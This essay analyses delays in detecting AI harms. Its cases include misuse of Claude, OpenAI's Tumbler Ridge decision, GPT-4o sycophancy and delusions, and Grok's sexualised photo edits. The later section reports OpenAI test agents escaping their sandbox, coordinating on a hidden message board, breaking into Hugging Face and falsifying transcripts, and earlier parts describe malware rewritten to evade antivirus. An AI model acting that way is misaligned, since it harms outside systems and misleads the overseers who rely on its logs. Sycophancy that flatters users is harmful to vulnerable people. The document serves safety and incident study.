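The investigation stage is better documented in the GTG-1002 case than in most. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the detection to mid-September 2025 and attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic says it began investigating immediately and spent the next ten days mapping the extent of the operation. It published its account on 13 November.

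If mid-September means the 15th, the investigation ended around 25 September and publication followed about seven weeks later, about 59 days after detection. We can't calculate the detection delay from these dates because none of them is the date the group first used Claude for the campaign.

During the ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. That seems a sensible way to handle an attack in progress, because a victim can start changing passwords long before anyone has worked out which government is responsible. A single date for confirmation would be somewhat artificial, because Anthropic must have been sure that some accounts were malicious while it was still finding others.

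### The durations in Anthropic's September report

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes about 40 operations but does not give both the date of the first activity and the date of the ban for any of them, so no exact duration of misuse can be calculated. Anthropic says it disrupted all of the operations between December 2025 and August 2026, which makes it possible to calculate a minimum or maximum duration for only three of them.

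| Operation | Starting point for the count | Possible ban date | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | 11 September 2025 (first exact date; the operation began earlier) | December 2025 or later | At least 81 days |
| A former editor at Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet | Before the Moldovan election of 28 September 2025 | December 2025 or later | At least 64 days |
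| Freelancers in Russia who were building software for a swarm of attack drones | Mid-May 2026 | End of August 2026 or earlier | At most about 108 days |

The minimum for the Moldovan case also assumes that the editor was already using Claude for the election stories, which Anthropic implies but does not say outright.

In the French case, the agency registered the sites' domains in mid-2025, and most of the fake accounts that promoted them date from June and July. The operation therefore lasted longer than 81 days, though Anthropic does not say when the operation first used Claude. It is unclear which delay the 81 days measure. Anthropic says it "detected signs" of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. If its staff noticed this that day, nearly all of the 81 days or more were confirmation delay. If they found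 it later while reviewing old articles, some or all of the time was detection delay. Anthropic also says it disrupted the operation early, meaning before the sites had built a real audience, though they had published at least 8,913 articles by then.

The measured delay in the drone case depends on the starting point. The freelancers created their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but started the drone project only in mid-May. They used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. Counting from the day the accounts opened would add months with nothing harmful to detect.

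Other cases have one useful date or a partial duration:

- Anthropic banned an account in June 2026 that was building a surveillance platform aimed at users in Iran and the Gulf. It found the project in its pilot stage but does not say when the work began.
- The accounts in the two toxin cases were banned in May 2026, again with no start date. In a third biology case, a researcher working on bird flu had used Claude for several weeks when Anthropic discovered the activity that month.
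- A French-speaking hacktivist attacked political parties and media organisations in the spring of 2026, and the campaign ran for a month on stolen access keys. Anthropic does not say whether a ban ended it.
- A fake news site that was part of an election-manipulation service in Malaysia dates from 10 May 2026, so it existed for at most 113 days before the ban. The service behind it may have been older.

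Anthropic counted traffic over periods of between ten days and three months for several of the campaigns to copy Claude's abilities. In a separate case, it counted more than 4,700 AI personas on a network of deceptive dating apps over two weeks in April. In all these cases, some of the traffic may have continued while investigators were watching it.

Most of the remaining cases have neither a start date nor a ban date. They include the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, the two students and their associates in China who attacked about fifty organisations, the thieves who targeted AI companies, the Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic, and the influence campaigns linked to Iran, Bangladesh and Kenya. The Chinese state surveillance cases, the platform in Mali, the rocket developers in Yemen and all three Chinese weapons cases also lack both dates.

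A figure of 130 days has been reported for GTG-20006's malware rebuilding loop, in which AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer detected it. The figure does not appear in Anthropic's report, and neither that report nor The Next Web gives a duration for the loop. Even a reliable figure would not show how long Anthropic failed to notice the group, because hiding malware from antivirus software on victims' computers is separate from hiding the group's conversations from Anthropic.

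Even with better dates, the published cases would not be a representative sample. Anthropic says it chose them because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical misuse. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that the company gives no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. An account that a classifier caught on its first day would probably not make an interesting case study, so the published cases may overstate the usual delay. They also leave out cases that Anthropic has never found, which would make them understate it.

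Guru and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 832 accounts, but they give no figures for the time from first activity to ban. The accounts came from automated safeguards and investigations by the threat intelligence team, and the researchers do not say how many came from each. They also selected accounts with enough recorded activity to classify in detail, which probably favours users who lasted longer, since somebody banned after one message leaves little to classify.

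The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the study to 56 per cent in the second. Attackers may have been doing more dangerous things or, as the researchers acknowledge, Anthropic may have become better at finding them. Recording how long each account was active before its ban would have made it easier to tell which, because better detection should shorten that time, while a change in what attackers do would not necessarily affect it.

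Some first signals come from outside the developer. Anthropic found the radio operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigators behind All Eyes on Wagner, and the Kenyan campaign after a tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service. A new kind of misuse may also have to happen once before the developer builds a monitor for it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. In response, Anthropic began developing a classifier for this type of activity.

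### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

In the cyber cases, the developer can ban an account, warn the victims and give the authorities technical evidence. Violence against people is harder to deal with, because a ban does not stop someone who has a weapon, and the only evidence may be a conversation about an attack that has not happened.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI later disclosed that its systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for content about violence, and that it had banned the account that month. It had considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees discussed the account and that some wanted to tell the police.

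OpenAI decided not to refer the case to the police because the conversations did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted them only after the shooting, about eight months after the ban. Better monitoring would not have shortened that delay, because the monitor had worked, people had read the conversations, and the company had confirmed a breach serious enough for a ban. The company still had to judge the danger, and its rule required more certainty than the conversations could provide.

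Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed the rule. A user no longer had to discuss a target, a method and a time before the company would consider a referral. OpenAI said it would have referred the account under the new rule. It also said specialists in mental health and behaviour would help assess difficult cases, and that it would set up a direct contact with Canadian police. The company found the shooter's second account only after police released the shooter's name.

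That second account supports one of the better arguments for a lower threshold. A developer that bans a user and tells no one loses most of its ability to see what that person does next. The user can open another account or move to another company's chatbot, where the reviewers won't know about the ban. If the user was dangerous enough to ban, there is a reasonable case for passing the information to someone who can still follow up.

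The police may also know things that the developer does not. Canadian police said officers had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns and later returned them. A conversation that looked ambiguous to OpenAI might have looked more alarming to officers who knew that history. No one can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the attack. But a threshold that depends on imminence requires the developer to judge from a transcript alone whether harm is imminent, which it is poorly placed to do.

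However, many people describe violence to a chatbot without intending to commit it. They write fiction, talk about being abused, or try to deal with thoughts that frighten them. If they expect a company to report them, some will stop asking for help. OpenAI said it was cautious partly because police arriving unannounced could distress young people and their families. A mistaken report can also leave someone with a police record, and in the worst case officers may arrive armed and expecting an attacker.

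In the earlier illustration, 9,720 real cases remain after the second filter each week. Suppose one in ten involves violent content and the developer refers all of those. The police would receive 972 reports a week, or about 50,000 a year. If each took four hours, they would occupy about 97 officers full time. Spread over the whole world, this workload is manageable, though a small force that received several reports at once might struggle. The effect on the reported users is harder to accept, because if one in a thousand of them would otherwise attack somebody, only about one report a week would concern a future attacker, and the other 971 would concern people who were not going to attack anyone.

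A single rule for reporting users to the police would be hard to apply in every country. Anthropic's September report describes a police academy student in China who used Claude to name ten private citizens for what the authorities call "control", which can include interrogation and close monitoring. A developer that reported alarming conversations to local police everywhere could expose some of its users to police who do this. It would have to decide which countries' police to trust, and an AI company has no obvious authority to do that.

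Police overload is a strong argument against sending the police every flag, since more than 99 per cent of the flags in the example are false. It is a much weaker argument against referring the small number of accounts that staff have read and banned for serious violent content. Those referrals could still lead to false accusations, but the risk depends partly on what the police do with a report. Checking a name against existing records is far less intrusive than sending officers to a house, and in Tumbler Ridge it would have shown the earlier visits and the guns.

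## Harms first noticed by users, families, researchers and the press

OpenAI's monitor could flag the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account because the conversations mentioned violence. Many harms leave less obvious signs. A user who talks to a chatbot every evening for three months may slowly come to believe that it has chosen him for a mission, although no single reply would alarm a reviewer. Some harms happen offline after the conversation ends, as when someone acts on bad medical advice. Others affect people who never used the system, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered.

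A harm may also be visible only as a change in a rate. Suppose 0.10 per cent of a chatbot's 800 million weekly users normally show signs of a mental health crisis, and an update raises this to 0.12 per cent. That is 160,000 more people a week, but people have crises for many reasons, so no single transcript could show that the update caused one. To detect the change, the developer would have to count the same signs in the same way before and after the update, using a large sample. Among 10,000 users, it would expect 10 cases before and 12 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

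### The flattering update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained online almost at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the problem was clear to the company by Sunday. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

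OpenAI therefore needed about three days to confirm the problem and one more to start removing the update. It published its full explanation on 2 May, five days after confirmation. This was much faster than in the other cases. However, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed many people to the problem.

Before the release, some expert testers had also warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against these favourable results. It released the model on the strength of the results, and later called this the wrong decision.

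Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. If so, staff had identified the problem before the version reached customers.

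The A/B test was badly suited to catching this harm because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had the same weakness and probably pushed the model towards agreeing with people. A direct test for sycophancy would have been a better check, and Anthropic had already developed one in 2022.

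### Delusions and self-harm

GPT-4o was still sycophantic after OpenAI removed the update. The company went back to a version from late March, which was among "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

Signs of a slower harm had already appeared in March 2025, when Altman and other executives received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The people writing were delighted, so a company that searched its inbox only for complaints would have missed these emails.

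Another signal came that same month from research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 recruits who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not take up the idea until months later, after reports that some users had been badly affected. The doubts about the study were reasonable, since people who are already unhappy may use a chatbot more. But a break reminder takes little effort to add and does little damage if the study is wrong.

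OpenAI could not tell how common the problem was because its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. Employees had worried about this kind of harm for years. In 2020, an app called Replika was using OpenAI's technology to provide artificial companions. That year Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and some of its answers were disturbingly detailed.

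Families learned of some cases only after a death. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family what he was planning. His parents sued in August, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. By late November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and the *New York Times* had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that the problem is serious, but they can't establish how common it is or how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT.

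OpenAI responded to the flattery with a rollback within days, but took months to respond comparably to the delusions. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, suggest that the difference was partly luck. Flattery affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots, and OpenAI could see from likes and reposts on X how many people had noticed it. Accounts of delusions appeared mostly on Reddit and in magazine features, as long stories about one person, which made a common cause harder to see. They add that delusions are also harder to fix, which is probably the more important reason. OpenAI could restore an older model in a day, but that would not have helped people whose beliefs had been building up for weeks.

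### The first estimates

OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed these signs on 27 October 2025, about seven months after the emails. The percentages below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
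|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so they can't be added together. To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and looked for matches in a statistical sample of real use.

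False alarms and missed cases can both distort an estimate of something this rare. Suppose only 0.02 per cent of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the system caught them all but also wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of everyone else. It would report 0.07 per cent, and most of that figure would come from false alarms. If the system instead made no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the same reported figure would mean a true share of 0.14 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, but its announcement does not give the error rates needed to correct the estimates.

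The estimates also count people who show signs of distress, whatever caused it. Many of them would have been distressed without ChatGPT, and some may have found it helpful. OpenAI did not publish the same measurement from before and after the sycophantic versions came out, which would be needed to learn whether they made things worse. It also warned that later figures may not be directly comparable with these, because its methods will change. Unless OpenAI also runs the new methods on old conversations, it may mistake the effect of a new method for a change in its users.

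OpenAI reported that its updated model gave unsatisfactory answers 65 to 80 per cent less often in these areas, but this doesn't show that fewer users came to harm.

### Grok and the altered photographs

In the third case, the harm was public from the start. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images in just 11 days*, X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people, including by removing their clothes. Many of the people pictured had no part in the exchange, and the users who made the requests had no reason to complain because they got what they wanted.

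Outsiders could count Grok's images because they appeared on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 65 per cent of the sample as sexualised, which implies about 3 million images overall. About 0.5 per cent appeared to show sexualised children, which implies about 23,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* also cites a *New York Times* figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

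These numbers are good enough to show a very large problem, but they are less exact than they look. The estimate for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains that the definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. Yet OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database built from news stories, describes all 3 million as non-consensual. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated".

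X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, 11 days after it appeared. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*, a summary of a *Guardian* story, reports that further restrictions followed after the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation disgusting and shameful. Those came on 14 January, and X and xAI also blocked the feature where it was illegal. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs after these changes. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok.

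The CCDH published its estimate on 22 January, eight days after the second set of restrictions, so governments had acted on examples and public anger without this measure of the scale. Each day of delay mattered far more than a precise count, because at the estimated rate Grok made about 270,000 sexualised images on an average day, including about 2,100 that appeared to show children.

Better detection would probably have helped less here than in the other two cases. Musk himself reposted images that Grok had made of him and others in bikinis, so he knew early on what the feature could do, though a joke picture of oneself is very different from an undressed picture of a stranger. xAI could also have checked a few hundred images on the first day, and if the share was anything like 65 per cent, the problem would have been obvious. The news accounts do not give a date on which xAI decided the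 harm was real, but the delay seems to have come more from slow containment than from slow detection.

### Searching social media for harm

If users post about a harm before the developer finds it, a program that scans their posts could help the developer find it sooner. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, using 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. All the researchers work at Google except one, who did the work there as a student.

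A Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, read posts from the 1,000 Reddit communities with the highest share of posts about AI harm and kept about 575,000 that described a harm or a serious worry. It summarised each one and extracted short descriptions of the problem, such as "API token leaks". The model then merged similar descriptions, arranged the most common ones into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, and assigned every post to one or more of them.

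The result includes harms that expert lists tend to overlook, such as grief when a company withdraws a chatbot people had grown attached to. About 8,500 posts fell into that group, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Rowe and colleagues say such changes became visible within days. They claim that the method can cut detection time from months to days, and that the remaining delay depends on when affected people choose to speak.

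Two researchers checked the first filter by reviewing 50 posts that the model had kept and 50 that it had rejected. Of the kept posts, 70 per cent were really about AI harm, so roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 posts kept in the full collection may not be. The reported recall of 0.97 gives kept and rejected posts equal weight, although the model rejected about nine posts for every one it kept in the full collection. That recall implies that one of the 50 rejected posts was a real case. If 2 per cent of all rejected posts were real cases, the model missed about 100,000 and its recall was nearer 0.80. This estimate rests on a single post, so the true recall could be much higher or lower.

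The later steps were fairly accurate. About 89 per cent of the category labels in a sample of 60 posts were correct, and 93 per cent of the summaries described a harm that was in the post. But the two human reviewers agreed on only about 72 per cent of the 60 posts, which suggests the categories are hard to apply.

The claim about speed is less well supported. The researchers built the categories after the fact, using all 18 months of posts, so they knew what to look for when they found the peaks. They also chose the communities by their posts from May and June 2026. This made communities that had become busy with AI complaints by then more likely to be included, which could exaggerate the growth in complaints. A fairer test would run the system on posts up to, say, March 2025 and see whether it flagged delusions before the press reported them.

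The filter looks for negative experiences, so it might have missed someone who believes that ChatGPT has revealed the secrets of the universe, since that person may describe the experience as wonderful. A worried partner might post instead, but probably later. People can therefore report harm long after it begins, and some people never report it.

Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Rowe and colleagues did not systematically test the model in languages other than English. More than 70 per cent of the posts concerned harm to the person writing. Some people wrote that they had been targeted with sexual images after a widely used tool added a photo-editing feature, but victims who haven't seen the altered photographs cannot post about them.

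The method is also vulnerable to false and repeated reports. The validation checks whether a summary matches the post, not whether the post is true, and the trends count posts rather than people. More than half of the posts about lost companions came from three communities. Many of those users were surely upset, but they also had a reason to post often, because OpenAI had briefly brought GPT-4o back after an earlier outcry. The method is therefore better for deciding what to investigate than for estimating how many people a harm affects.

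### Collecting reports directly

Dai and colleagues propose a more organised channel, called aggregated individual reporting, through which anyone affected by a particular AI system can describe what happened. The organisation running the scheme combines the reports over time and decides in advance what pattern would trigger action. For ChatGPT, the trigger might be many reports of dangerous flattery after an update, and the action might be to restore the previous model. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

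Dai and colleagues draw partly on the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. Officials look for illnesses that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, rather than treating one report as proof that the vaccine caused an illness. Doctors had noticed heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the reports helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start could have shown this sooner.

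They contrast this with the US database of complaints about banks and lenders. The agency that runs it passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to reply. That may help the customer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new laws that resulted from patterns across complaints. An AI developer could likewise answer every complaint and still not notice that thousands of people have made the same one.

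Reporting schemes can also give a false picture of which users are harmed most. Suppose 1 per cent of adult users experience some harm and one in ten of them reports it, while 3 per cent of teenage users experience it and one in fifty reports it. The scheme receives 10 reports per 10,000 adults and 6 per 10,000 teenagers, so teenagers appear safer although they are harmed three times as often. Changes in the number of reports from one group are more reliable, provided its willingness to report stays the same. But a famous lawsuit could double the number of reports without any change in the harm.

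Dai and colleagues acknowledge that reports can be noisy, that people may try to manipulate the system, and that many won't report if reporting is difficult or they don't know they can. A scheme could check a subset of reports in detail or ask for the transcript. Requiring an account and a transcript would remove many duplicate and made-up reports, but it would also exclude people shown in altered photographs and bereaved parents who don't have their child's password. A sensible scheme would therefore accept reports without proof and count them separately.

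A developer that runs the scheme itself can check reports against its own records and change the model quickly, but it can also ignore the results. An outside body is more independent but has less information and may run out of money. Neither arrangement guarantees a faster response. In April 2025, OpenAI knew of its testers' doubts but still released the update.

### Whether developers have a duty to look

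Both channels depend on somebody noticing a harm and speaking up. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers must look for harms themselves. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has power over another person's interests and has agreed to act for that person. Lange thinks a developer whose assistant people rely on for months is in a similar position, because it controls how the assistant behaves and invites users' trust, while users cannot check what it is doing.

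A fiduciary has a duty to find out what it needs to know to judge competently. A user who reads one reply at a time may not notice that his beliefs have shifted over several months, but the developer could see the pattern across many users. Lange argues that a developer that could detect such a pattern but doesn't is failing in its duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm. He wants developers to monitor for gradual change as well as emergencies, write down what they will do when they find it, and let independent reviewers examine any claim that monitoring would cost too much.

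By March 2025, OpenAI had good reason to look for signs of distress in users' conversations. It had the emails and the study of heavy users, and it was already searching conversations for fraud. The case for a duty to look therefore does not depend entirely on comparing an AI company to a trustee. Not everyone will accept that comparison, and legal scholars have disputed similar proposals for online platforms.

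The strongest objection to this monitoring is that it is intrusive. Conversations about suicide or delusions are among the most private people have. Rowe and colleagues describe a Reddit user who had treated a chatbot as a therapist, later deleted the account, and was "terrified I'll be flagged by the police". Fear of being watched, like referrals to the police, may keep some people from seeking help. Lange grants that a duty to know gives the developer more power over users, and he leaves open how to balance that duty against privacy. He distinguishes a system designed to protect privacy from one designed to let the company avoid learning about harm, but a company could easily present the second as the first.

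How intrusive the monitoring is depends on what the developer wants to learn. To estimate how many users show signs of a crisis, it can analyse a sample of conversations without identifying anyone. Repeating this after each update would be enough to detect a change in the rate, and the loss of privacy seems acceptable if the developer deletes the sample afterwards. Following one person's decline over several months is much more invasive, because the developer has to keep the conversations and link them to that person.

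A developer could recruit volunteers for a study, though they may differ from the people at greatest risk. Someone who thinks a chatbot has given him a secret mission, for example, may not want to join. But OpenAI and MIT had already followed 981 volunteers this way, and they published their warning about heavy use seven months before OpenAI released its first estimates.

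## When the developer's own agents cause the harm

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found that agents in their cybersecurity tests had broken into other organisations' systems, and they took between eight days and more than six months to notice. OpenAI's agents had exploited software flaws to get out of their test environment, while a configuration mistake had given Anthropic's agents access to the internet. A developer should notice harm sooner in its own tests than anywhere else, because it starts the tests, keeps the transcripts and can stop the agents at any time. It also mostly avoids the conflict between protecting customers' privacy and detecting misuse.

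### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents in the test ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the case gives dates for the main events. The table shows the number of days from each event to 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, and to 26 August, when it published the report.

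| Date in 2026 | Event | Days to the link | Days to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices disallowed internet access by agents | 55 | 92 |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and let the test continue | 23 | 60 |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to open a security incident | 15 | 52 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 9 (from 11 July) | 46 (from 11 July) |
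| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 4 | 41 |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | 1 | 38 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face | 0 | 37 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | – | 36 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | – | 0 |

OpenAI told the public ten days after 11 July, which looks fairly quick, but the delay was 56 days if counted from late May.

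The split between detection and confirmation also depends on what counts as the first signal. If it was the alert of 19 July, the detection delay was eight days and the confirmation delay was one. But Hugging Face's public post was also a signal, and OpenAI knew about it by 17 July. Counting that as the first signal makes the detection delay about six days and the confirmation delay about three. If the observations in May and June count, OpenAI had its first signal before the break-in began, so there was no detection delay, and OpenAI's difficulty was in recognising what its staff had already seen.

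### Warnings before the break-in

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board where agents in separate runs were exchanging information. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they should have had no access. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents misused other people's Hugging Face accounts to upload a file to the site. This was 51 days before Hugging Face disclosed anything, though OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the upload with the July break-in.

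On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool raised an alert about activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not have to stop. This was a clear missed opportunity, because people had investigated a real signal and partly understood it.

The 5 July alert came after the agents caused an outage in the software hosting the board. Responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the software, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt it. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

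OpenAI says the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" at that time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. But one team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it eight days before the second alert.

OpenAI dealt with the software flaw much faster than with the agents' behaviour. Security teams have an established routine for reporting flaws to suppliers, and OpenAI reported this one on 6 July, a day after the alert. It apparently had no equally clear rule about whom to tell when agents in different tests started working together. The company acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident.

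The right decision in June was less obvious at the time than it is now. ExploitGym requires agents to attack computer systems, so a responder who saw them attacking something could have taken it for a messy part of the test. Models also often look for shortcuts in tests, which OpenAI regards as a common problem. This defence is much weaker for July, when the agents had taken over and crashed a shared service.

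OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The earliest actions took place on other companies' systems, where Hugging Face could not have seen them. OpenAI says the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's own servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July.

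The public accounts do not give an exact time of detection. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last action came after the security team had cut off network access. The team must therefore have noticed the intrusion by 14:14 on 13 July, at most two days and ten hours after the agents first took data from the servers.

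The attack was easier for Hugging Face to detect because it hit Hugging Face's own servers, whereas OpenAI would have had to spot it among the activity of many agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face access credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that the address of one of OpenAI's internal systems had appeared in its investigation. Asking about that address on 17 July might have connected the attack to OpenAI three days sooner, but we can't tell because OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found it.

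### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited three researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face.

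Within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents had joined the message board and sent over a thousand messages. Even a poor monitor would have had a fair chance of detecting this if it had been running. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of flagging each message, independently of the others, it would have had about a 63 per cent chance of raising at least one flag in the first thousand messages. The true chance could be lower because real messages resemble one another, but the lack of monitoring on the board was clearly a bigger problem than a monitor's low recall would have been.

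OpenAI did not stop the attack. Activity declined from 12 July as many of the agents' runs ended, and the alert that led OpenAI to intervene came a week later. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many runs ended then. The length of the attack is therefore weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI could have contained it.

The researchers can't explain why the earlier warnings went no further, because OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its own investigation process. They had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that they also faced pressure because a report that seemed too harsh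 might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, although only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. The disagreement matters because developers rely on transcripts to work out when a harm began, and may have no other record to check them against if they find the harm months later.

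### Publication in stages

OpenAI (2026) first told the public about its role in the Hugging Face hack on 21 July, a day after linking the hack to its own agents. That statement did not mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI first disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August. Hugging Face published its detailed timeline on 27 July, 30 days before OpenAI published its own.

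Some of that difference is reasonable. OpenAI had to reconstruct months of activity on its own systems as well as the attack on Hugging Face, and its early account of the agents' motives needed correcting. It first said that the agents wanted the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Publishing a short early statement and then a full report is sensible, provided the company makes clear which parts are preliminary, as OpenAI did.

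The one-day publication delay is probably not typical, because Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. OpenAI was much slower with one of the incidents it disclosed in September. It found out on 25 May that a model had tried publicly exposed access keys. If it confirmed this the same day, at least 99 days passed before it told the public. The discovery came in the same week that the team first observed agents on the internet.

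### OpenAI's 30-minute goals

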